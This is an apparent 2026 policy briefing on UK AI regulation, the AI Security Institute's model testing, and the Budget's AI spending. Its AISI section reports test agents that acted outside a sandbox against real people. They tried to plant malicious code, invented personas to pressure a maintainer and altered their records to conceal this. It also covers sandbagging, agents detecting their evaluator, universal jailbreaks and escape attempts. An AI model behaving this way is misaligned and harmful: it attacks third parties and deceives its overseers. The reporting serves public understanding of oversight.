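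A separate AI bill looks unlikely for now. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could not simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

### The main options

Reynolds was responding to the most prominent proposal, mandatory testing, which would require companies to let outside experts examine a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. Byrne's committee lists the lack of legal powers to access models as one of ten gaps in British law. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, has called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

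Reynolds fears that companies would respond to a UK AI law by keeping their models out of Britain. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that "proposing rules with no one to regulate" would be as bad as having no rules. Officials also worry that if a new regulator is created, AISI could lose the early access that companies now give it voluntarily. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

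Byrne is right that Britain can legally make testing a condition of sale, as it does for cars, and punish companies that don't comply. Reynolds's point is about bargaining power, because a company can decide that British customers are not worth the trouble. Losing access to frontier AI would hurt Britain. Government pilots that used it to look for weaknesses in official software found and dealt with 1,352 of them across 18 departments.

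Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some idea of the risk. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has a dedicated AI law and Britain does not, so the figures fit the idea that regulation delays or prevents some releases. But companies still released the great majority of their models in the EU on time, and a frontier AI law cannot explain Britain's 7%, because Britain has none. However, the EU is a much larger market, so companies might accept stricter rules there than they would in Britain.

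Incident reporting would be easier to introduce. A developer would have to tell the authorities when a model escaped its limits or caused serious harm, and perhaps when it nearly did. Koopman reported in October that ministers were considering such a duty for autonomous systems, and Byrne's committee lists the lack of one as another gap. The duty would not delay any release. Britain could fine a foreign company with British customers for failing to report an incident, but it would first have to find out about the incident. This makes protection for whistleblowers, also on the committee's list, more important than it may seem.

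Licensing would go furthest, requiring a company to get a permit before training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. Chakrabarti's questions pointed towards licensing, but Narayan resisted the comparison with medicines. The committee's ten gaps do not include the lack of a licensing system, but they do include the absence of safety evidence before release, and a licensing body would want that evidence. It would also have to know what a safe model looks like, and AISI told Burnham in November that current safety techniques had serious limits. A British permit requirement would also not apply to training in Texas or California.

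Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some peers want an emergency power, or "kill switch", to shut down dangerous AI systems. Byrne's committee noted that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. With such a power, ministers could order British data centres to stop running a model, or British hospitals and banks to disconnect from it. They could not switch off a computer in another country, so an AI agent attacking Britain from abroad would carry on. They also could not recall an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The committee wants stronger safeguards before such a release because nobody can reverse it.

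The committee thought no single measure would be enough, so it proposed specific rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It presented these partly as a growth policy, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. That is plausible, but the measures would have to work to build that trust.

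### Duties already in force in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones have to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU authorities. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the market.

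California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for developers this large. Neither law requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

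Our American company therefore already has to write these reports for California and the EU, and giving the British government a copy would cost it very little. It seems very unlikely to leave the British market over that. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against mandatory testing, because neither California nor the EU requires an outside body to run tests before every release.

He also said that no single country could pass such a law. California, though only a state, has the advantage of being home to most of the companies, and the EU has the advantage of its size, with about 450 million people. Britain has neither advantage, so it would probably do better to copy duties that companies already accept than to create stricter ones alone.

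### The G20 plan

The government wants to work with other countries on AI rather than act alone. In September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. He wants "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency and safety, which each country would put into its own law. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and changed their banking rules at home.

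The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it and most frontier AI companies are based in one or the other. But it works by consensus and cannot make law. In 2008 the US government wanted an agreement because its own banks were failing, and it hosted the first leaders' summit in Washington. This time, hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in".

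A more realistic aim may be an agreement among willing countries on how to test models and report incidents. American companies could follow it even if the US government did not sign it. Byrne's committee is more ambitious and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

Britain has been slow to ratify the last such agreement. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. Britain had not ratified the convention by February 2026, and the MP who raised the matter said no other signatory had either. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to ratification but said the work required was extensive.

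The government also has to decide what it wants other countries to sign. Breese argued in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, while some campaigners pressed for action on superintelligence and others on harms AI already causes. Events have since supported her. In late October ministers were considering stronger powers to test models before release. Six weeks later Reynolds, who runs one of Narayan's two departments, said a legal duty to test would be counterproductive.

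The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a power to demand tests from the suppliers of essential services is narrower than a duty on every frontier developer. But ministers have not publicly explained the difference, and a foreign government that Burnham asks to require independent checks could reasonably ask why Britain doesn't require them itself.

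## How the AI Security Institute tests models

Britain's AISI runs independent checks on frontier models, but companies choose whether to undergo them. Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release.

### Access by agreement

AISI's director said companies show it unreleased models because they want to know about any dangers in their software, according to *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025). The companies also get expert testing from a body that isn't a competitor. AISI has argued that a state tester can bring national security knowledge that a private firm would struggle to match.

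AISI focuses on models likely to match or beat the best available. It has wider research partnerships with some developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the protections built into their models. According to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI does that work so that governments learn about the risks and the companies make their systems more secure. Those aims usually fit together, but they may conflict if AISI thinks a model isn't ready and its developer wants to release it.

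The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. That may be why Anthropic declined to give AISI early access that month. The companies restored access after 17 days.

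### What AISI measures

AISI's tests fall into four main areas. The examples come from the list of publications kept by AISI.

| Area | What the testers want to know | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Can the model find weaknesses in computer systems and combine them into a full attack? | Seven models attempted attacks on two simulated networks |
| Biology and chemistry | Could the model help someone do dangerous scientific work? | Coding agents tried to rebuild specialist biological AI tools from limited published information |
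| Autonomy | Does the model go beyond its instructions, escape its limits or undermine oversight? | Agents tried to break out of sealed test environments |
| Safeguards | How hard is it to get past the model's protections? | An automated attack produced "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's protections across many kinds of request |

Safeguards need separate tests because a model can have a dangerous ability and still be fairly safe to release if its protections hold. AISI often measures ability with the protections switched off, then attacks the protections to see how long they last. In the February test, universal jailbreaks succeeded against the best-defended systems, so a company cannot assume its filters will stop a determined attacker.

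### From the task to the result

An evaluation begins with a task that has a clear measure of success. Testers can measure a model's knowledge by asking it hundreds of questions and having software mark the answers. Cyber tests are more elaborate. In a "capture the flag" exercise, an AI agent has to find a piece of data hidden behind a security weakness. In a cyber range, the agent has to carry out a longer, multi-step attack on a simulated network of several machines.

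The testers put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment isolated from AISI's other systems, and give it the tools an attacker might use. AISI wrote much of the software for this and published it. Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's main evaluation tool, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

For many cyber tests, AISI also switches off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had got past the filters. If they were left on, an attack might fail only because the filters blocked it.

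The same model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another, so testers run the model many times on each task and count the successes. They also decide how much compute the model may use on each attempt. AISI found that raising this limit changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress, so a low score may mean only that the model ran out of compute.

Finally, the testers examine the transcripts, which record what each agent did step by step. Software searches them for anything odd, and experts read the important parts. A score alone can mislead because an agent may reach the right answer by a shortcut, without using the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

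### Results from 2026

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. It found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and, more importantly, significant improvement on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. An agent has to get every stage of such an attack right, so finishing one is stronger evidence of real danger than solving a single puzzle. However, a simulation leaves out a good deal, including staff who might notice the intruder.

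AISI has also compared closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models, had about the same cyber ability as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another open model, and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models.

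### The incident in July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that went wrong and produced the institute's most widely reported finding of the year. The test compared an old cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, with their cyber filters off and access to the open internet.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

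In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

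Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than the other models, in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was under other conditions.

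AISI accepted some of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and its monitoring was not designed to follow the test in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve legitimately. This cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agents had what they needed. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

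This is awkward for a body that may one day judge how well companies contain their own agents. To its credit, AISI found the problem through its own procedures, published an account in August and planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. After AI companies disclosed similar incidents, some commentators wondered whether they were stunts to show off powerful products, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AISI episode counters that suspicion, because AISI has no model to sell.

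AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only at the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by then the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The pause overlapped with the dispute over access, so for part of September AISI lacked both its usual access to new models and its full range of tests.

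AISI also began studying the same behaviour in simulations, where no real software maintainer is at risk. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

### What happens to a finding

AISI shares its findings with the developer, Britain's national security bodies and other governments. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says this helps companies strengthen their safeguards and decide how to release a model. AISI also publishes some results, though it has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker.

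Cooperation between AISI and developers leads to fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Narayan told Computer Weekly in December 2025 that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

If a company disagrees with a finding, it can release the model anyway. Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI can argue its case, warn ministers or publish its findings. But it could lose access to a company's next model if it publishes against the company's wishes, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

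A company can also refuse to take part and face no penalty. AISI could still test the model after its release, as any customer could, but the filters would hinder its tests, and it would probably find a serious problem only once the public was using the model.

### Turning good practice into standards

AISI also tries to influence companies by describing good practice. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where it wanted to see progress. That publication, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), concentrates on the period before release, when a company is training a model, testing it and perhaps already using it in-house. AISI argues that rapid progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that dangers now emerge during development.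 The work follows from Andy Burnham's promise to the United Nations of standards for secure development and "appropriate transparency".

AISI wants to work out good practice with frontier developers and others, and this could later feed into formal standards. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA and issued the same month, describes such practice more concretely. It lists ten voluntary practices for agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. Under the guidance, a company should monitor for unexpected activity, keep the evidence and be able to shut an agent down. Before restarting the agent, the company should check that its containment works. It should also notify the people affected and the government. AISI's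 own incident would have tested nearly all of these practices.

The UK government published a voluntary list of safety processes, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, in 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, when ministers were urging companies to publish their safety policies. Such a list can describe good intentions, but a formal standard has to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets it. AISI's director warned in March 2025 that mature standards were some way off because developers were already looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

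EN 304 223, a European standard for the cyber security of AI, began as a voluntary British code of practice. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification with a guidance document, then took it through the approval procedure for a European Norm. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a method for checking whether products comply was still in development.

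Even a formal standard usually remains voluntary until lawmakers or regulators rely on it. Parliament could require companies to meet it, or a regulator could treat compliance as evidence that a company has done its duty. Ministers could do this, for example, in the regulations they plan under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes standards as a way to put AI regulation into practice, since laws tend to set a general duty and leave the technical detail to others.

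The government could act sooner by refusing to buy AI services that fall short of a standard. This would need no new Act and would matter to any company that wants public contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar approach for the firms that test AI. Under their proposal, AISI would help set the requirements for work on critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them.

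### The extra £120 million

On 24 October, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million to test new AI systems, study their capabilities and risks, and develop technical standards. It did not say how many years the money would cover. AISI has previously put its government funding at about £66 million a year. The new money would raise that by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

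Testing agents that work for longer takes more compute, and live monitoring also costs money. AISI will also want more staff. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than a hundred technical experts, but it competes for staff with companies that pay far more.

Higher pay would solve only part of the staffing problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also mentions rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance. Experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings, a serious handicap in a field that recruits worldwide.

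### Where testing falls short

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In April 2026 it reported that an agent had worked out it was at AISI, despite being in a sandbox that was supposed to conceal the institute's identity. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

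The July incident raises the opposite problem, that a test may make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real use. AISI could not establish when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. If it thought everything was fiction, it may have behaved differently than it would in real use. AISI's best option is to read the transcripts closely and vary the test conditions, but neither can prove what a model would do when nobody is testing it.

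Short access periods are another constraint because they leave less time to repeat runs or use the large compute budgets that reveal a model's full ability. AISI has published a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, so that staff can use their compute on the uncertain cases.

Even lengthy testing before release can come too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An agent can escape or cause damage during that time, as OpenAI's did in July, and a check at release would miss it. AISI has begun to respond by testing the systems that companies use to monitor their agents, and its October paper on good practice is largely about internal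 use. Byrne's committee wants to go further and counts weak controls on internal use among the gaps in British law.

Testing helps least with open-weight models, since nobody can recall one if AISI finds a danger after its release. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its protections. In October AISI studied leaving dangerous material out of the training data as a possible remedy for biological models. The method worked well at first, but further training could undo it.

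Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so when AISI finds a dangerous cyber skill in a new closed model, it can treat the result as an early warning that an open model may soon have the same skill. The National Cyber Security Centre can then tell British organisations what to prepare for. They get less warning if the gap narrows or if AISI sees the closed model late.

AISI's access therefore still depends on goodwill. In February Narayan cited its unusually good access as a reason not to change its legal position, but the 17-day interruption weakened that argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should make itself less dependent on early access by supporting British testing firms and doing more of its own research, though they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The committee would prefer a legal right to see the models. That would help against a reluctant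 company, but in September it was the White House that asked the companies to hold back, and an American developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably follow its own.

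## What the October 2026 Budget spends on AI

AISI's £120 million is part of a package that the chancellor, John Healey, divided among more than a dozen projects. Most of the money is for protection against threats such as cyber attacks and new diseases. British AI companies get a smaller share, and research on jobs gets very little.

### The items

HM Treasury announced most of the spending on 24 October. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gave the fullest list that day. Koopman reported two more items, the National Agentic Security Unit and the money for public services, when Healey delivered the Budget on 28 October.

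| Item | Amount and period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £65m for disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Finding software flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy |
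| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to defend computer networks |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investing in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60m | Buying research and development |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting AI agents that escape control, and responding to them |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Joint work with mayoral authorities |
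| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Studying AI's effects on productivity and jobs |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Chip design skills |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | A prize competition |
| Research on AI and work | £10m a year | Studying how AI will change jobs and industry |

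Only two of the thirteen amounts have a stated time period, so the rest are hard to judge. For example, £60 million is a large budget if spent in one year but a modest one if spread over five. If every project ran for three years, the package would cost roughly £240 million a year. For comparison, the official forecast in the Treasury's Budget report is that debt interest will cost the government £14 billion a year more than expected in the spring.

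The four security items from 24 October (biosecurity, AISI, the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield) total £415 million, about 69% of £600 million. The Sovereign AI Fund's £60 million is 10%. Healey's two additions on Budget day were also for security, so the balance hardly changed. Some of the security money will also go to British companies, through the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security firms.

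### From £600 million to £700 million

The items announced on 24 October add up to £621 million, excluding the annual sum for research on work. EconoTimes calculated this total and noted that the government had not given one. News organisations rounded the figure to about £600 million or "more than £600 million".

The two Budget-day items bring the sum to £685 million. Koopman's total of more than £700 million probably also includes the research on work, since two years of it would bring the sum to £705 million and three years to £715 million. Both sums exceed £700 million without the model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would add up to £200 million more.

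It is less clear how much of the money is new. The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, had already given AISI £240 million and the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the Sovereign AI Fund, up to £500 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury called October's £120 million and £60 million "additional", which would raise AISI's allocation by half and the Sovereign AI Unit's by about 12%. Koopman also described the AI Economics Institute's £23 million as additional. These three items, which total £203 million, are the most likely to be new money.

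Another £210 million is for three new organisations, the Biosecurity Lab, the NERV Centre and the National Agentic Security Unit. But a department can pay for a new organisation by cutting something else. The Treasury says in its Budget report that all Budget policy is "fully funded", which means only that the government has found a source for the money.

It is least clear whether the remaining £272 million is new money. Officials had published plans for the Cyber Shield in July, so at least the idea was old. Healey had also launched a competition for British AI companies at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina, which the government publicised as *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The £60 million for procurement could extend that competition or be part of it. The amount of new money is probably well above £203 million, but the headline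 total may overstate it.

### What the Biosecurity Lab will do

The AI Biosecurity Lab will start by working to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the world's first organisation dedicated to AI and biosecurity. The government has not yet explained the lab's methods in detail, but existing disease surveillance gives a good idea of where AI could help.

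Surveillance starts with samples from patients, farm animals or sewage. A machine reads the genetic material in each sample, and software compares it with the genomes of known organisms. Most of the material will match. An AI model trained on many genetic sequences could help with the rest by estimating what an unknown organism is, or whether a mutation might help a known virus spread. Scientists would then examine the suspicious samples in a laboratory and warn the health authorities if necessary.

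False alarms are a serious problem for any such system. Suppose it screens a million samples a year, ten of which contain a dangerous new pathogen. If it wrongly flags one harmless sample in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten real ones, and somebody will have to check them all. The initiative's other £65 million, part of which is for surveillance, may therefore matter as much as the AI models.

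Testing is often the slowest part of developing a vaccine. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but trials, manufacturing and approval took until December. Better AI could not have saved much time on that design, though it might help a lot with new drugs or with diseases for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine. The lab also intends to speed up testing and will work with the medicines regulator on how to regulate medicines designed by AI.

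The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its funding. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Including the animal health agency makes sense because many new human diseases start in animals. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) noted that the announcement gave no director, site or start date.

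The lab will also need tight security. The Cabinet Office accepts that AI could make harmful biological work easier, and a tool that predicts which mutations make a virus more dangerous would interest attackers as much as defenders. Keeping the lab secure may be difficult because it also wants to work with universities, foreign companies and private donors.

### Free models from OpenAI and Anthropic

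OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models, so the lab can't spend them on salaries, laboratory equipment or another company's products.

A gift of credits costs the company less than its stated value, because companies set the prices of their own models and those prices normally cover part of the cost of past training. A company with spare computing capacity gives up even less. The credits are still worth a good deal to the lab, which would otherwise have had to pay for much of this use. Stan compared the credits to Nvidia's offer earlier in October of $250 million for UK research on AI safety, which was also in computing power, not cash.

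The special access may be worth more than the credits, because the government could buy ordinary use of a model itself, but only the developer can agree to relax the filters on a closed model. AI companies block many questions about dangerous biology, including ones a biosecurity lab needs to ask, because they cannot tell a scientist from a terrorist. Under "trusted access", a company lets approved users do work that its filters would otherwise stop. OpenAI offers this through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense.

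The arrangement could work against the government's aim of relying less on foreign technology. For every pound of public money, the lab could receive two pounds of credits from American companies. If its scientists build their methods around those companies' models, the lab will have to pay for the models or start again with others when the credits run out. It could also lose access sooner, as AISI did for 17 days in September. A similar interruption during an outbreak would be much more damaging.

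Narayan said in the Treasury's announcement that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". That does not rule out this deal, and the lab will have other suppliers. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide AI models for biology. Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, will join research projects and may offer access to its Gemini models. The lab could reduce the risk further by keeping control of its data and designing its software so that one model can replace another. It could also keep open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded.

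The gifts affect Narayan's other aim, restraining the companies, less directly. OpenAI and Anthropic get no formal say over regulation in return, and AISI will still test their models. But a minister considering a legal duty the companies dislike will know that they can withdraw support from one of his most prominent projects. The companies also gain a good reputation in Whitehall and a group of government scientists who know their products well. This is a reason for the government to publish the terms of the gifts, including what would happen if either company withdrew.

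There is also a good argument for taking the help. Advanced AI models create some of the biological risk that the lab will work on, so it is fair for their makers to contribute to the defences. Refusing would leave British scientists with weaker tools without making the companies less powerful. The drawback is that the companies choose the size and conditions of a voluntary gift. Under a levy on frontier developers, Parliament would set these, and the lab could buy from any supplier.

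### AI agents as cyber defenders

Healey gave a combined £130 million to the National Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre. The shield will use AI agents to defend computer systems, and the centre will use AI to look for flaws in them.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on protecting computer systems, set out its plans for the shield on 7 July. It aimed to use frontier AI to "identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk". SecurityWeek reported that the NCSC wanted AI companies, universities and operators of critical infrastructure to help. The NCSC is hurrying because, according to SecurityWeek, finding a flaw, which once took weeks, now takes minutes, and attackers can exploit flaws much faster than organisations repair them. The NCSC had not yet seen an attack run autonomously from start to finish on real systems.

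An agent defending a hospital's network might detect that an office computer had started copying patient records at three in the morning. It would check for an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled backup. If it found none, it could disconnect the computer, work out how the intruder got in and search for other machines with the same weakness. Human experts can do all this, but it may take them hours, and many organisations have nobody on duty at night.

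The agent could disconnect a machine by mistake, which would be a nuisance in an office but could kill someone in an intensive care ward. AISI's test agents had attacked real people and organisations three months before the Budget, so ministers have good reason to be careful. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Treasury did not say how far the shield's tools would act without human oversight.

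It would be sensible to let agents act alone where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, and to require an engineer's approval elsewhere. The government is considering a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. That would be a good way to find out which actions need approval, and it might also show whether waiting for approval slows the defence so much that the attack succeeds anyway.

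The NERV Centre's job is simpler, at least technically. According to Stan, Narayan told the BBC in October that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems. The same week, a set of flaws called PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said that AI was exposing weaknesses in the digital world and that "we need to padlock our systems".

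After the centre finds a flaw, it has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell whoever runs the system. The owner then has to get or write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Ministers can tell government departments to do this, and the official pilots earlier in the year did deal with the weaknesses they found. A private water company may be slower, and some hospital equipment runs on software so old that its maker no longer repairs it. If the centre finds flaws faster than owners fix them, it will build up a long list of ways to attack Britain that a hostile state would want to steal.

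The £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities should help with repairs, but it is a small sum for so many organisations. Britain's schools alone would get about £750 each if all the money were split among the roughly 32,000 of them. The government can make the money go further by buying services centrally, and it has other cyber programmes. Before the summer, for example, ministers promised £90 million over three years to strengthen cyber resilience, with support for small and medium-sized businesses, Computer Weekly reported.

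A change in the law could eventually do more than either project. Koopman reports that ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and on how to tackle insecure technology at source. When faulty software leads to an attack, the seller's customers often bear most of the cost. If the seller had to pay more of it, it would have a stronger reason to find the flaws before selling the product.

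The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will address a newer problem, AI systems that act outside their intended controls, by developing ways to monitor them and respond to incidents. Its work could overlap with AISI's research on the same behaviour and the NCSC's work on cyber attacks, so the government will have to decide who takes charge in an emergency. The gap in British law on reporting will also limit the unit, because it cannot respond to an escape that it has neither detected nor been told about.

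### What workers get

Healey promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind". The funding for this is £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. If the two sums are separate, as Stan's account suggests, they total nearly £18 million a year, or about 50p for each person in work in Britain. The money pays for research, not for retraining or income support.

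The government was already setting up the institute in March, before the Budget. A minister told Parliament that month that it would work with the government's Future of Work Unit on productivity and the labour market (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister also repeated an ambition, announced in January, to improve the skills of up to 10 million workers. Healey's promise therefore doesn't rest on the research money alone, although the October package added little else for workers.

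Research on this question is worth funding because the British evidence is still thin. In 2025 Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British firms by how much of their staff's work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed firms cut employment by about 4.5% relative to the others, and junior jobs by about 5.8%. This suggests AI was hurting people at the start of their careers most. That autumn, about one in six employers surveyed by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. Such expectations are weaker evidence than actual job losses, since plans change.

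Neither finding is conclusive. The minimum wage and employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, both rose in April 2025, making young people more expensive to hire. Comparing firms removes some of this effect, because all employers faced the same tax rise, but the firms most exposed to AI may also have differed in other ways. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so these studies may understate its current effect.

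The 5,000 job cuts at Barclays show how hard it is to blame a particular job loss on AI. The bank's profits had just fallen short of expectations, so it might have cut jobs anyway. Executives may also prefer talking about AI, which sounds modern, to talking about disappointing results. But AI may allow a bank to cut so many people and still do the work.

A good institute could help separate these explanations. The tax authority already receives payroll data from employers every month, so researchers could quickly see whether jobs for young people were disappearing from particular industries. They would also need to know which firms use AI and for what, which is harder to find out. The first results could come too late for some people losing their jobs now, but they would help ministers decide where to spend retraining money.

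The Treasury's hopes for growth make the question more pressing. According to Koopman, it cited OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's yearly productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for a decade. After ten years, an hour of work would produce 4% to 14% more than it otherwise would have. Workers could receive this gain as higher pay or shorter hours. But a bank that does the same work with 5,000 fewer people has also become more productive, and its former staff may get none of the gain.

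Unions wanted the government to influence that choice directly. In August 2025 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of most large British unions, called for conditions on public money for AI, so that companies would use AI to support workers and not to replace them. It also published a poll in which about half of adults were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Such conditions would be fairly easy to attach to the Sovereign AI Fund or the procurement scheme, because the government chooses which companies to pay, but they would not affect Barclays, which is not seeking that money.

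### What business and budget analysts made of it

Many technology executives wanted the government to spend much more. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported that a group of them asked in September for £20 billion of investment in British AI. The whole Budget package is about 3% of that. The executives warned that Britain could lose resilience and influence, though some of their companies presumably hoped to receive part of the money. Two days before the Budget, Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, reported a similar warning that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign technology companies unless the government produced a comprehensive strategy.

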